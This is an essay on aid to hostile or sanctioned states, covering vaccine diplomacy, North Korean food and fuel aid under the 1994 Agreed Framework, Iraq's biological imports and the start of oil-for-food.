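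Smallpox was still infecting at least 10 million people a year when the WHO stepped up its eradication programme in 1967. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO's World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. In *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, Hotez (2017) counts US–Soviet work on vaccines among the most productive contacts of the Cold War.

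Both governments also saved money. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and border checks against a disease it no longer had. International aid to the programme totalled roughly $100 million over the thirteen years from 1967, so the United States saved more in one year than all the donors combined had spent.

The Soviet government also had a secret interest in smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, said the weapons programme had produced the virus as a weapon. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their people. Donating vaccine did not help the Soviet Union develop the weapon, but its excellent record in the eradication programme did not mean its intentions were peaceful.

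### Why vaccines are hard to turn against people

A finished vaccine dose can only be used to immunize someone. It can keep soldiers healthier, but it doesn't give an army a new weapon or help police repress people. Diverting vaccine also does less harm than diverting most other goods. If a general takes a dose meant for a nurse, the nurse loses protection, but the general becomes less likely to infect other people. Anyone reselling stolen vaccine has to keep it cold and find buyers before it expires.

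Infectious diseases can cross borders, which gives a donor a selfish reason to help even a government it dislikes. Hunger in a hostile country poses no such physical danger to people abroad, so cooperation on vaccines is probably more durable than most other aid. The motive is much weaker for diseases that don't spread between people, such as cancer.

Donated vaccines can still strengthen a regime in other ways. Officials can vaccinate loyal people first or claim credit for the doses, and the donation can substitute for vaccine the state had planned to buy. Iran, for instance, was ready to pay about $244 million for COVID-19 vaccines, and a gift of the same doses could have saved it the full amount.

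The people who run a vaccination programme can also misuse it. *China's Vaccine Diplomacy and Its Implications for Global Health Governance* mentions that the CIA has used vaccination programmes to gather intelligence. In 2011 it sponsored a fake hepatitis B campaign, using real vaccine, in Abbottabad, Pakistan, hoping to obtain DNA from Osama bin Laden's family. After the press exposed the campaign, militant commanders banned polio vaccination in some areas, and gunmen murdered vaccinators. The deception also gave hostile governments and movements a real case to cite against Western health workers.

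### North Korea's refusals

COVAX was an international scheme, run by the WHO and two vaccine organisations, to supply COVID-19 vaccines mainly to poor and middle-income countries. In May 2021 it offered North Korea nearly 2 million free doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and in August nearly 3 million doses from the Chinese company Sinovac. North Korea accepted neither offer and also turned down offers from China, Russia and South Korea that year, according to Asia Society's *COVID and North Korea*.

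Together, the two COVAX offers would have provided enough vaccine to give about 2.5 million people, a tenth of the population, two doses each. As far as outsiders know, the government was not buying any vaccine at the time, so the donation would have saved it almost no money.

The government, which claimed to have no cases, said it refused the Sinovac doses because other countries needed them more. It objected to the AstraZeneca vaccine because of the risk of rare side effects, according to a think tank close to South Korea's spy agency cited in South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. The worry had some basis, since several European countries had restricted the same vaccine to older people after cases of unusual blood clots.

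Analysts quoted by the newspaper suggested other motives, including doubts about how well the vaccines worked and a wish to save face or prove that isolation was enough. Amnesty International's *North Korea* says that COVAX also required transparent distribution and monitoring. The regime is unusually hostile to foreign monitors, and it had closed its borders so tightly that the last of the UN's international staff had left. Asia Society reports that the leadership privately described getting vaccines as a top priority. It also reportedly tried to steal vaccine technology, which would have let it avoid monitoring. This does not prove that monitoring was the decisive objection, since North Korea also refused offers from friendly governments.

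On 12 May 2022, North Korean state media reported an Omicron outbreak in Pyongyang, and Kim Jong Un ordered nationwide lockdowns, according to Amnesty International (2022). The Wilson Center's *What Can the Korean War Teach Us About Bringing COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that North Korea and Eritrea were then the only countries without a COVID-19 vaccination programme.

North Korea eventually reported about 4.8 million cases of fever and 74 deaths, which is one death per 65,000 cases. South Korea, where most people had been vaccinated, was recording roughly one death per thousand cases. The North Korean death count is therefore almost certainly far too low, and outsiders can't estimate how many people the refused doses would have saved.

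### Iran's ban on American and British vaccines

Iran's government wanted to buy foreign vaccines. Its first order from COVAX was to be 16.8 million doses, enough for about a tenth of the population. South Korean banks held Iranian money that could pay for the order, but they would not guarantee the transfer because they feared the United States would seize the funds. On 28 December 2020 the head of Iran's central bank said the banks now had American approval, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

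Eleven days later, on 8 January 2021, Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, banned imports of vaccines made in the United States and Britain. He called them "completely untrustworthy" and suggested that the two countries might want to contaminate other nations. About 200 members of parliament asked for the ban to cover French vaccines too. DW's *Iran leader bans COVID vaccines from UK and US* (2021) reported that the ban effectively shut out the three leading vaccines that regulators had approved by then. The Iranian Red Crescent dropped its plan to accept 150,000 Pfizer doses from American donors.

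Iranian officials repeatedly blamed US sanctions for blocking payment for Covid vaccines but later admitted that Washington had given permission, according to Iran International's *Iran Supreme Leader Bans US, UK Covid Vaccines Amid High Casualties*. The sanctions did delay the order, even though vaccines were exempt. When that problem seemed to be solved, Iran's supreme leader banned vaccines from the US and UK.

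Setad, a business conglomerate controlled by Supreme Leader Khamenei, also stood to gain from the ban. It was developing a vaccine called COVIran Barekat, which the ban protected from its strongest competitors. There is no proof that this was the motive for the ban. Khamenei had distrusted the West for decades, and hostility to the United States was rising at the time for other reasons.

The Iran Primer's *One Year of COVID* lists the ban as one of several causes of the vaccine shortage that followed. By the official count, more than 59,000 Iranians died of COVID-19 in the first year, and that total more than doubled by the end of 2021. The ban can't explain all of these later deaths, because rich countries had bought most of the early supply and the Pfizer vaccine needed very cold freezers that few Iranian clinics had.

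Officials also did not apply the ban to every vaccine of Western design. In April Iran accepted AstraZeneca doses from COVAX that a South Korean factory had made. After a summer in which reported deaths peaked at more than 700 a day, the government imported vaccine on a large scale, mostly from the Chinese company Sinopharm. More than half the population had received two doses by the end of the year. That suggests Iran could have vaccinated people sooner if it had bought from every available supplier, though how much sooner depends on how many doses the companies would have sold it in early 2021.

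### Cuba's vaccines and the technology it gave Iran

Cuba made its own COVID-19 vaccines under an American embargo. It had invested heavily in biotechnology since the 1980s, and in 2021 its regulator authorised Abdala and Soberana 02, both developed by state institutes. Cuba ran short of many ordinary medicines and of syringes, which foreign charities helped to supply. Even so, more than four fifths of its people were fully vaccinated by the end of the year, a higher share than in the United States.

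In January 2021, the same month as Khamenei's ban, Cuba's Finlay Institute agreed to test Soberana 02 in Iran and transfer the technology for making it. Iran's Pasteur Institute ran a trial on about 24,000 people and produced the vaccine as PastoCovac. In the trial, two doses prevented about half of symptomatic infections, and adding a booster raised that to about 65 percent. The vaccine protected better against severe illness. Iran gained a useful vaccine, a manufacturing process and trained staff, none of which a Western government could later withdraw.

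The two countries had made a more controversial deal in the 1990s, when Cuba sold Iran the technology for a hepatitis B vaccine and other medical products. José de la Fuente, who had directed research at the Cuban institute that developed them, wrote in 2001 that he was profoundly disturbed by the sale, because Iran could use the same skills and equipment for weapons. The next year John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, accused Cuba of supplying dual-use biotechnology to hostile states and of doing limited research on biological weapons. American intelligence agencies later became less confident that Cuba had done such research, and nobody has shown publicly that Iran used the Cuban technology for anything but medicine.

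Hepatitis B vaccine protects infants from a virus that can cause liver cancer decades later, so a domestic supply was a large benefit for Iranians. The suspicion was also reasonable, because outsiders could see that a vaccine factory was making vaccine but not what else its staff might learn to do. The IAEA had the same difficulty with its former fellows.

### How Iraq used lawful biological imports

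In the 1980s Iraq imported disease-causing microbes, equipment and supplies that medical laboratories use every day, and it used some of them in a weapons programme. The US Senate's banking committee, chaired by Donald Riegle, reported in 1994 that an American supplier had sent samples of dangerous microbes to Iraqi state bodies in the second half of the 1980s, under export licences from the Commerce Department.

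The exports were lawful, and each had a plausible purpose. Scientists need such samples to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests, and collections around the world routinely sent them to universities and health ministries. The United States also favoured Iraq in its war with Iran, which gave officials little reason to look for problems. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programme had used imported samples, including some from the United States. Iraq had also converted part of a foreign-built animal vaccine factory to weapons work.

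The inspectors found some of their best evidence by adding up Iraq's purchases. Iraq had imported far more of one ordinary laboratory supply than its hospitals could have used, and Iraqi officials could not explain where the rest had gone. No single supplier could have seen the pattern, because Iraq had divided its orders among companies in several countries. In July 1995 the officials admitted that Iraq had produced biological agents for war. In August, after the former head of its weapons programmes had fled to Jordan, they admitted that Iraq had also put the agents into weapons.

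Iraq might have found other sources if the United States had refused, so it is hard to say how much the American exports contributed. But the case shows why the means of making medicines need different rules from the medicines themselves. The Iraqi programme gained a good deal from a factory and the staff to run it, which could also have produced vaccine for years, but it would have gained very little from a million finished vaccine doses.

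Compliance is harder to verify in biology than in the nuclear field. An inspector can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but microbes multiply, so an initial count is of little use in judging later quantities. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but has no inspectorate. Since the early 1990s, a group of supplier countries has instead coordinated export controls on biological materials and equipment.

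### What the WHO's benefit-sharing rules promise

The WHO has tried to settle in advance who gets vaccine in a pandemic. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, under which countries share flu viruses and companies that use them contribute something in return. In *Africa*, Huvos, who heads the framework's secretariat, calls it the only functioning global system of this kind for public health.

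A company that receives virus samples signs a contract with the WHO. Under the model contract published by WHO, a maker of flu vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it comes off the production line
- reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed amount of antiviral drugs
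- reserve an agreed amount of antiviral drugs at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license that technology free of royalties

The 10 percent figures are negotiable between 5 and 20 percent. A company can also choose two of the other options and set aside no vaccine. WHO's *Influenza* calls these commitments advance supply agreements. Companies also make yearly payments towards preparedness. They would make the promised vaccine only after a pandemic began. There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether governments would let their factories export a tenth of their output while their own citizens were waiting.

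The Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025 (WHO, 2025), would cover other diseases and set a higher target. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. They would donate at least 10 percent of their production and offer the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. A manufacturer making 50 million doses a month would aim to provide 10 million, including at least 5 million free.

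The WHO would distribute these products according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. Any state may join the agreement. Neither the agreement nor the 2011 model contract excludes sanctioned governments. Because distribution depends on need rather than alliances, North Korea could qualify if it had an outbreak.

The terms are much weaker for the means of production. The agreement encourages countries to share technology and know-how "as mutually agreed", which it defines as willingly undertaken, so a company could refuse to help an Iranian factory. It also preserves national export controls on pathogens. Governments have agreed to aim for a fixed share of finished products but left most technology transfer voluntary. After Iraq, this distinction seems sensible for hostile states, but it also leaves friendly poor countries dependent on foreign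 factories.

Sanctions could still keep a country from receiving the doses it was promised. Iran and other sanctioned states proposed a paragraph to protect their health financing from "unilateral coercive measures", their term for sanctions that the UN has not imposed. The officials running the negotiations removed it without consulting those states, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. Iran abstained when a committee voted on the agreement in May 2025 and complained that the text did not address such measures, the World Socialist Web Site (2025) reported. Free doses would avoid the payment problem that delayed Iran's COVAX order, but doses sold at affordable prices would not.

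The agreement also gives the WHO no power to make governments change their policies or vaccinate their people, so Khamenei's ban and North Korea's refusals would still have been possible under it. Even if a manufacturer keeps its promise in full, people in North Korea can still receive nothing.

### The unfinished annex

None of the new rules is in force. Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which would set out how the system works and which manufacturers it covers. Negotiators missed their deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the assembly gave them another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

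Countries disagree mainly about how firmly access to pathogens should depend on sharing the benefits. In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, submitted draft contracts that would bind users of pathogen samples and data from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries answered that blanket obligations could slow research, burden small companies and lead scientists to avoid the system. In July the African group proposed that countries keep control of their samples and data, while the EU proposed connecting existing laboratories and databases under common rules.

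When the ninth formal round opened on 2 November 2026, Algeria, speaking for the African group, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After two weeks of talks, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The negotiators now aim to finish in time for the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

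The United States, home of Pfizer and Moderna, left the WHO in January 2026, so the annex may do little to bind some of the most important manufacturers unless they join voluntarily. Even if the assembly adopts the annex in May, the agreement will take effect only after 60 countries or regional organisations ratify it. The assembly has asked governments to follow the rules voluntarily if a pandemic starts before then.

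## North Korea: food aid, fuel oil and two unfinished reactors

In August 1995, after floods had destroyed crops, North Korea appealed for international aid for the first time. Over the next ten years foreign governments committed more than $2 billion in food. For much of that time the United States and its allies also sent fuel oil and worked on two nuclear reactors for the country, in return for North Korea halting its plutonium programme.

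### The famine and the food

Hunger in North Korea began before the floods, as harvests fell after the Soviet Union stopped supplying cheap fuel and fertiliser. Haggard and Noland (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, estimate that the famine killed between 600,000 and one million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. Other estimates run from 220,000, a figure close to the government's own, to 3.5 million.

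Haggard and Noland's earlier *Hunger and Human Rights* (2005) reports that the United States was the largest donor, giving over $600 million worth of food, or about 2 million tons. Most of it went through the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency. In 1998 WFP aimed to help feed 6.5 million of the country's 23.5 million people, mainly children, mothers and the elderly, according to GAO's *North Korea Restricts Food Aid Monitoring* (1999). WFP estimated that China sent more than 2 million tons between 1995 and 1999, but outsiders did not know how much of this was given and how much was sold cheaply. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* reports that China and South Korea delivered almost all their food directly, with virtually no monitoring.

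### The ration system and the monitors

Farm workers, about 30 percent of the population, received grain at harvest. Most other people depended on the public distribution system, which sold them a ration at a low price, with the amount set largely by their job. Miners and other heavy labourers were entitled to 800 grams of grain a day, soldiers and high officials to 700, and old people to 300. Officials got only rice, while most people outside Pyongyang got more maize than rice. Good jobs went to people whose family background the state considered loyal, so political rank affected how much a family ate even before the system broke down.

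WFP's food passed through the same system. State trucks, trains and barges carried it from the ports to county warehouses run by committees of local officials. From there it went to about 43,000 nurseries, schools, hospitals and other institutions. WFP paid the government $8 for every ton it moved by truck. North Korean officials filled in the waybills that tracked the trucks. The waybills did not cover food on trains or barges, or the last stage from the warehouses to the institutions.

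By 1999 WFP had 46 staff in the country, including about 19 full-time monitors, who made more than 300 visits a month. They could not bring Korean speakers, so they relied on interpreters supplied by the government. Officials approved each week's plan and then chose which school or hospital the monitors would see. About 90 percent of the institutions had never had a visit. WFP would have been content to check a tenth of them if it could have picked them at random. Because officials made the selection, good conditions in the schools that monitors visited were weak evidence about conditions in the rest.

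The government also closed whole counties to foreigners. The number of closed counties fell from 174 of 211 in 1996 to 49 in 1999, which WFP took as a sign of growing trust. But in 1998 the authorities sent 14,738 tons of WFP food to counties they had declared open, and the army then kept the monitors out. WFP withheld $117,901 in trucking payments, though the food was worth over $4 million at the average cost of American aid. WFP also adopted a rule of "no access-no food" and reduced its planned deliveries by the amount intended for closed counties.

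### How much went astray

Nobody could measure diversion directly. The available estimates differ in what they count as well as in how people made them.

| Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Relief workers who spoke to Haggard and Noland | 10 to 30 percent | Confidential interviews with people who knew their own organisations' operations |
| Good Friends, a South Korean aid group | Up to 50 percent, including 30 percent to the army | Not explained |
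| Nearly 1,000 refugees in China | Under 5 percent had received aid; 98 percent of those who knew of it thought the army got most | A survey of people who had left, and of what they believed |
| State Department and WFP, 1999 | No evidence of significant diversion to the army or elite | Monitoring visits and North Korean records |
| GAO, 1999 | Insufficient evidence either way | A review from abroad, after North Korea refused entry |

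WFP was trying to feed about 30 percent of the population in the early 2000s. If 10 to 30 percent of its food was diverted, the missing food could have fed between 700,000 and 2 million people.

An estimate by European Commission officials fits the middle of that range. They thought that kindergartens and nurseries had inflated their numbers of children by 25 to 30 percent. If a kindergarten with 100 children claimed 130, 23 percent of its rations were for children who did not exist. The real children may have eaten some of the extra food, or the staff may have taken it home.

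Much of what the estimates count as diversion was less sinister than soldiers stealing food. Under one European programme, three hospitals with trained staff were supposed to receive a special milk for severely malnourished children, but an inspector found it in homes for babies in two cities. The children there presumably needed food too, but this milk can kill if staff give it incorrectly.

WFP argued that the army had little reason to steal its wheat, because soldiers had first claim on the rice harvest, grew their own food and could eat what China sent. Haggard and Noland also think people exaggerate military theft. But even if soldiers stole little, foreign wheat for schoolchildren made it easier for the state to feed its own rice to soldiers. Haggard and Noland write that China reputedly gave food directly to the army so that North Korea could say WFP's food did not go there.

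### Aid for sale

Haggard and Noland worry more about officials who sold the grain. Market prices were at least three times the ration price, so anyone who controlled a warehouse could make a large profit. Photographs from North Korean markets show rice in sacks marked as gifts from the United States and Japan. In a video from the city of Chongjin in July 2004, a trader says that the rice on sale was aid for the victims of a train explosion at Ryongchon that April.

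The sales also helped some people. If an official sells grain meant for a nursery, the children there lose meals and the official gains money, but the extra grain lowers the price for everyone else who shops at the market. This mattered because the ration system never fully recovered. In the mid-2000s it supplied less than 350 grams a day per person, well below the roughly 450 grams a person needs to survive, and city families had to find the rest elsewhere. Some spent 80 percent of their income on food. Market grain also reached people whom WFP did not target, such as unemployed adults without children, as long as they could pay.

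Haggard and Noland call the effect on welfare ambiguous. Monitors could have learned more by following market prices than by counting sacks in warehouses, but the government generally kept them out of the markets.

### Whether aid replaced imports

A larger loss may have come from cuts in commercial food imports. Haggard and Noland found that North Korea made these cuts as aid arrived, while people were still starving. After a few years, over 90 percent of the grain entering the country was aid or came on concessional terms. They conclude that the government used the aid largely to save foreign currency, which it could spend on weapons and luxuries. In 1999, when it bought less than 200,000 tons of grain, it also bought 40 MiG-21 fighters and eight military helicopters from Kazakhstan.

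They calculated that if North Korea had kept importing as much food as in 1993 and had also received the aid, its food supply would have exceeded normal demand in every year. Even without aid, imports at the 1993 level would have kept the supply above the minimum that people needed to survive.

There are good reasons not to treat the whole fall in imports as aid replacing purchases. GAO lists North Korea's inability to afford imports among the causes of the hunger. China had begun to demand hard currency and sharply reduced its grain exports to North Korea in 1994, before the large aid programmes started, so aid cannot explain the whole drop from the 1993 level. The terms of China's later shipments are unknown, so it is unclear how much of that grain was aid and how much was trade. Haggard and Noland concede that donors might have given less if North Korea had kept buying.

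The fighter jets show that the government had some foreign currency that it did not spend on grain. Because the MiG-21 is a 1950s design and second-hand ones are cheap, the purchase does not show that the government could have kept importing grain at the 1993 rate. Some substitution very probably took place, but the import figures don't distinguish between what the state chose not to buy and what it could no longer afford.

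The regime also gained politically. By the mid-2000s, foreign aid equalled about three quarters of the food that the state claimed to hand out through the ration system, but only 63 percent of the refugees surveyed knew that foreigners were sending food.

### Why Médecins Sans Frontières left and WFP stayed

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) first worked in North Korea in late 1995 and returned in 1997 to supply clinics and treat malnourished children in several provinces. According to Binet's *MSF and North Korea 1995-1998*, part of the charity's own history of its public statements, MSF's 13 foreign staff worked under close surveillance and could not assess needs for themselves or check where their supplies went.

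MSF's head of mission reported that hospitals had padded their registers with "fake malnourished" children, while the authorities denied MSF's staff access to the children who were worst off. Refugees told another MSF team in China that international aid went first to the army and to people the regime considered loyal or useful. When MSF tried to renew its agreement in August 1998, the only project the government offered was importing raw materials for the state's drug industry. MSF refused and left on 1 October. It called on donors to stop sending aid until they could check that it reached the most vulnerable people.

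MSF admitted to GAO that it had no proof that a large share of the food failed to reach the people it was meant for. It based its case on working conditions that would have kept any charity from obtaining such proof. In its statement on leaving, MSF (1998) quoted one of its doctors, Eric Goemaere, who said it was hard to go while so many lives were still in danger, but that aid had to be impartial and accountable to help those who needed it.

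WFP drew the opposite conclusion from similar conditions. It put the need for food first and pointed to its gradual gains in access. Its executive director visited in August 1999 and reported that children looked healthier and more were attending the schools and nurseries that received food. A group of American charities that monitored part of the aid also believed most of it reached the right people, although they could not verify the amounts.

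Later surveys give some support to WFP's position. In 1998 about 62 percent of young children were stunted (too short for their age) and 16 percent were wasted (dangerously thin for their height). In 2004 the figures were 37 and 7 percent. Aid may explain only part of the decline, because the surveys used different methods and left out some counties, and harvests had partly recovered. The improvement was also uneven, with stunting at 26 percent in Pyongyang and 47 percent in South Hamgyong, an eastern province.

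Relief agencies never agreed on a common position. The Humanitarian Practice Network (1999), a forum for aid workers, reported that some agencies thought North Korea's unusual openness to foreigners was too valuable to risk by arguing about transparency, while others feared that lenient terms would become permanent. A united threat to leave might have won better terms, but only if China and South Korea had joined in. In 2005, when both countries were sending plenty of food, North Korea told WFP to end its emergency programme. In 2008 it accepted Korean-speaking monitors as part of a deal for 500,000 tons of American food, but it ended that programme in March 2009, after about 170,000 tons had arrived.

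### The nuclear bargain of 1994

North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. Like CIRUS in India, it ran on natural uranium, and a plant at the same site could separate plutonium from its used fuel. North Korea was also building two much larger reactors of the same general type, one at Yongbyon. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The next year it announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor. They contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and the United States considered bombing the site.

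On 21 October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, which ended the crisis. They would carry it out in this order:

1. North Korea would freeze the reactors and the separation plant at once, and IAEA inspectors would stay at Yongbyon to watch them.
2. The United States would arrange for heavy fuel oil to make up for the lost energy. The schedule was 150,000 tons by October 1995 and then 500,000 tons a year until the first new reactor was running, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks.
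3. An international consortium would build two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003.
4. When a significant part of the first reactor was complete, but before the key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would have to let the IAEA account for all the plutonium it had ever made.
5. North Korea would then give up its old fuel and dismantle the old reactors.

Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but it is harder to divert unnoticed. The reactors need enriched uranium, which North Korea could not yet make, so a foreign supplier could have stopped them by withholding fuel. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), in 1995.

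Each side held back what the other wanted most. North Korea did not have to disclose its past nuclear activities until the new reactor was well advanced, and KEDO could withhold the reactor's nuclear parts until North Korea had made that disclosure. This limited what either side could lose if the other cheated, but it also meant that a delay at one stage held up all the later ones.

### The oil

The oil was easier to monitor than the food because only seven heating and power plants, including one at Yongbyon, were allowed to burn it. KEDO fitted meters to the pipes that fed the boilers. Its choice of fuel was also a safeguard, since heavy fuel oil is a thick residue that cannot run a tank or a jet and yields very little petrol or diesel.

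By July 1999, KEDO and the United States had supplied North Korea with 1.9 million tons of heavy fuel oil at a cost of $222 million, according to a GAO official's testimony, *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework* (Jones, 1999). Each year's 500,000 tons met about 45 percent of the country's need for this fuel.

The meters often failed because the electricity supply was erratic. From January to April 1999 they did not work at Sonbong, the plant that burned over half the oil, and during those months North Korea reported unusually high consumption there. The figures returned to normal once KEDO repaired the equipment. North Korean officials blamed a shortage of hydropower and a leaking storage pit, but consumption had not jumped in the three previous winters. Nobody monitored the oil in storage tanks or on trains.

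The State Department accepted that North Korea had used perhaps 5 percent of the oil, or 75,000 tons, for unauthorised purposes. Most estimates of the share of food aid diverted are much higher, though the comparison is rough. Critics in Congress cared more about what the United States was getting from the deal as a whole. At a 1999 hearing, *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II*, one speaker complained that the range of North Korea's missiles was growing along with American aid.

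### The delays

The American side fell behind first. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing and were slow to fund the oil. By 1998 KEDO was $47 million in debt and late with its deliveries, and North Korea had responded by starting maintenance work on the plutonium separation plant, a senator complained in *Senate Hearing 105-652*. KEDO did not break ground for the reactors until August 1997 and poured the first concrete for a reactor building in August 2002, a few months before the original target date for completion.

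North Korea also caused delays. It spent months objecting to a South Korean reactor design, although South Korea was to pay most of the bill. KEDO's members held up their work after North Korea landed commandos on the South Korean coast from a submarine in 1996, and again after it fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. North Korea also would not let the IAEA start checking its past plutonium production early. The IAEA expected the check to take three or four years, so if North Korea waited until the deal required it, the half-built reactor would stand idle while the IAEA did its work.

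Food became part of the bargaining too, although Washington denied any link. In 1999 American officials wanted to inspect a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri that they suspected contained a reactor. North Korea agreed to a visit around the time the United States promised more food, and the inspectors found empty tunnels.

### The uranium dispute and the collapse

In October 2002 American diplomats told North Korean officials in Pyongyang that they knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The Americans believed that the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so. The freeze covered only the plutonium facilities, but the deal also required North Korea to take steps to implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both had renounced enrichment.

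The United States let a shipment of 43,500 tons of fuel oil go ahead that month while it consulted its allies, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *US continues North Korean fuel oil shipments*. KEDO suspended deliveries in November. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It then restarted the small reactor and separated the plutonium from the 8,000 rods, which had been in sealed cans since the mid-1990s. KEDO stopped construction at the end of 2003, with the reactors roughly a third complete, and gave up on them in 2006 after spending about $1.5 billion.

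It is still unclear how far the uranium programme had got by 2002. American intelligence officials said in 2007 that they were less sure of its progress than they had been. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. This proved that it had pursued enrichment seriously, but did not establish when it had reached that scale.

### What the freeze bought

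Defenders of the deal argue that it stopped North Korea from making more plutonium. The small reactor produced about 25 megawatts of heat, somewhat over half as much as India's CIRUS reactor, and could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for one bomb. The eight-year freeze therefore prevented up to eight bombs' worth, and also kept North Korea from extracting the plutonium in its stored fuel rods.

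The two unfinished reactors matter more in this calculation. They were designed to produce about 1,000 megawatts of heat between them, enough to make some 250 kilograms of plutonium, or 40 bombs, a year. They decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never completed them. It might not have finished them even without the freeze, because its economy was collapsing, so 40 bombs a year is an upper limit.

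Critics answer that the United States was paying a government that was cheating. Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department, later said that officials had known about the enrichment work since 1998, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Agreed Framework*. Oil shipments continued for four more years. They may also have saved North Korea money, although it is again hard to know how much oil the state could have afforded to buy. The freeze left the old fuel rods in the country, so North Korea could resume the frozen work within weeks.

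Both accounts can be true, since the inspectors were monitoring plutonium and the cheating involved uranium. The oil looks cheap, at around $60 million a year, if the deal is judged only on plutonium. The deal did much less to change what the regime wanted. The half-built reactors did nothing for the population, who gained only whatever heat and light the seven plants supplied.

### Aid access in 2025 and 2026

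More than 40 percent of North Koreans are undernourished, according to the World Food Programme's *DPR Korea*. Agencies have had to estimate such figures largely from outside the country because the UN's foreign staff left during the pandemic and had still not been able to return in 2025.

UN sanctions allow humanitarian aid, but agencies usually need an exemption from a Security Council committee to ship equipment. On 18 September 2026 the committee cleared an American charity, IGNIS Community, to send medical equipment for children with developmental disabilities. *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children* (Reddy, 2026) reports that this was the first exemption the committee had confirmed in four months.

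A country can refuse aid even after the sanctions exemption is granted. In May 2026 the same committee approved a South Korean plan to send 1,431 items of medical supplies to a hospital in Pyongyang. When South Korea announced this in October, Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, rejected the offer on two successive days, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister again pushes back against Seoul's medical aid offer* (2026). Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official rebuffs Seoul's medical aid offer as "grave provocation"* (2026) reported that she objected to the wording of the exemption request, which mentioned a lack of medicines and worsening public health, and called it "an insult to our state". South Korea had to describe a need to get the exemption, and that description gave North Korea a reason to refuse. North Korea would probably have refused anyway, since Kim also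 said it had nothing to exchange with the South.

Other foreigners may have more success. *What Health Diplomacy Can Offer US-DPRK Engagement* (Han and Hong, 2026) argues that cooperation on health could give Washington a practical way to re-engage after years of stalled talks. *Swiss delegation visits North Korea to prepare launch of first diplomatic office* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Switzerland sent a delegation in October to prepare its first dedicated political office in Pyongyang, a step towards restoring its presence after more than six years.

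## Oil-for-food: Iraq's supervised trade, 1996 to 2003

Oil-for-food was a UN programme that let Iraq sell oil while under sanctions, as long as the money went on civilian goods and other uses the UN approved. Unlike North Korea, which received food aid as a gift, Iraq paid for its imports with its own oil, and outsiders only authorised and supervised the trade. The programme bought about $37 billion of goods in six years for some 24 million people, or roughly $250 per person a year.

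### Why Iraq refused in 1991 and agreed in 1996

The UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) reports that Iraq had been importing about 70 percent of its food and that the government quickly began to ration food to households. After the 1991 Gulf War, the council kept the sanctions in place to make Iraq disarm.

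That year the council twice offered to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine. Iraq refused, saying the terms infringed its sovereignty. Its leaders also feared that relief would remove the pressure on the council to lift the sanctions entirely, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, chaired the committee, which the UN set up to investigate corruption in the programme.

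By early 1995 support for the sanctions was weakening, and the United States and other council members proposed terms that Iraq might find easier to accept. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled Iraq and told outsiders about its secret weapons programmes. The council then put off considering whether to lift the sanctions, and Iraq decided to negotiate. The two sides signed an agreement on 20 May 1996, after about fifty meetings.

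### How the money moved

1. Iraq's state oil marketing company agreed a sale with a foreign buyer. UN oil experts negotiated the pricing formula every month, and a sanctions committee of diplomats from the 15 council members approved it.
2. The buyer paid into an escrow account at a French bank in New York. The UN controlled the account, and Iraq could not withdraw money from it.
3. Iraq drew up a list of the goods it wanted for the next six months, and the UN Secretary-General approved the list.
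4. An Iraqi ministry signed a contract with a foreign supplier. UN staff checked the price and the goods, and any member of the sanctions committee could object.
5. Inspectors at the border certified the goods, and the bank paid the supplier.
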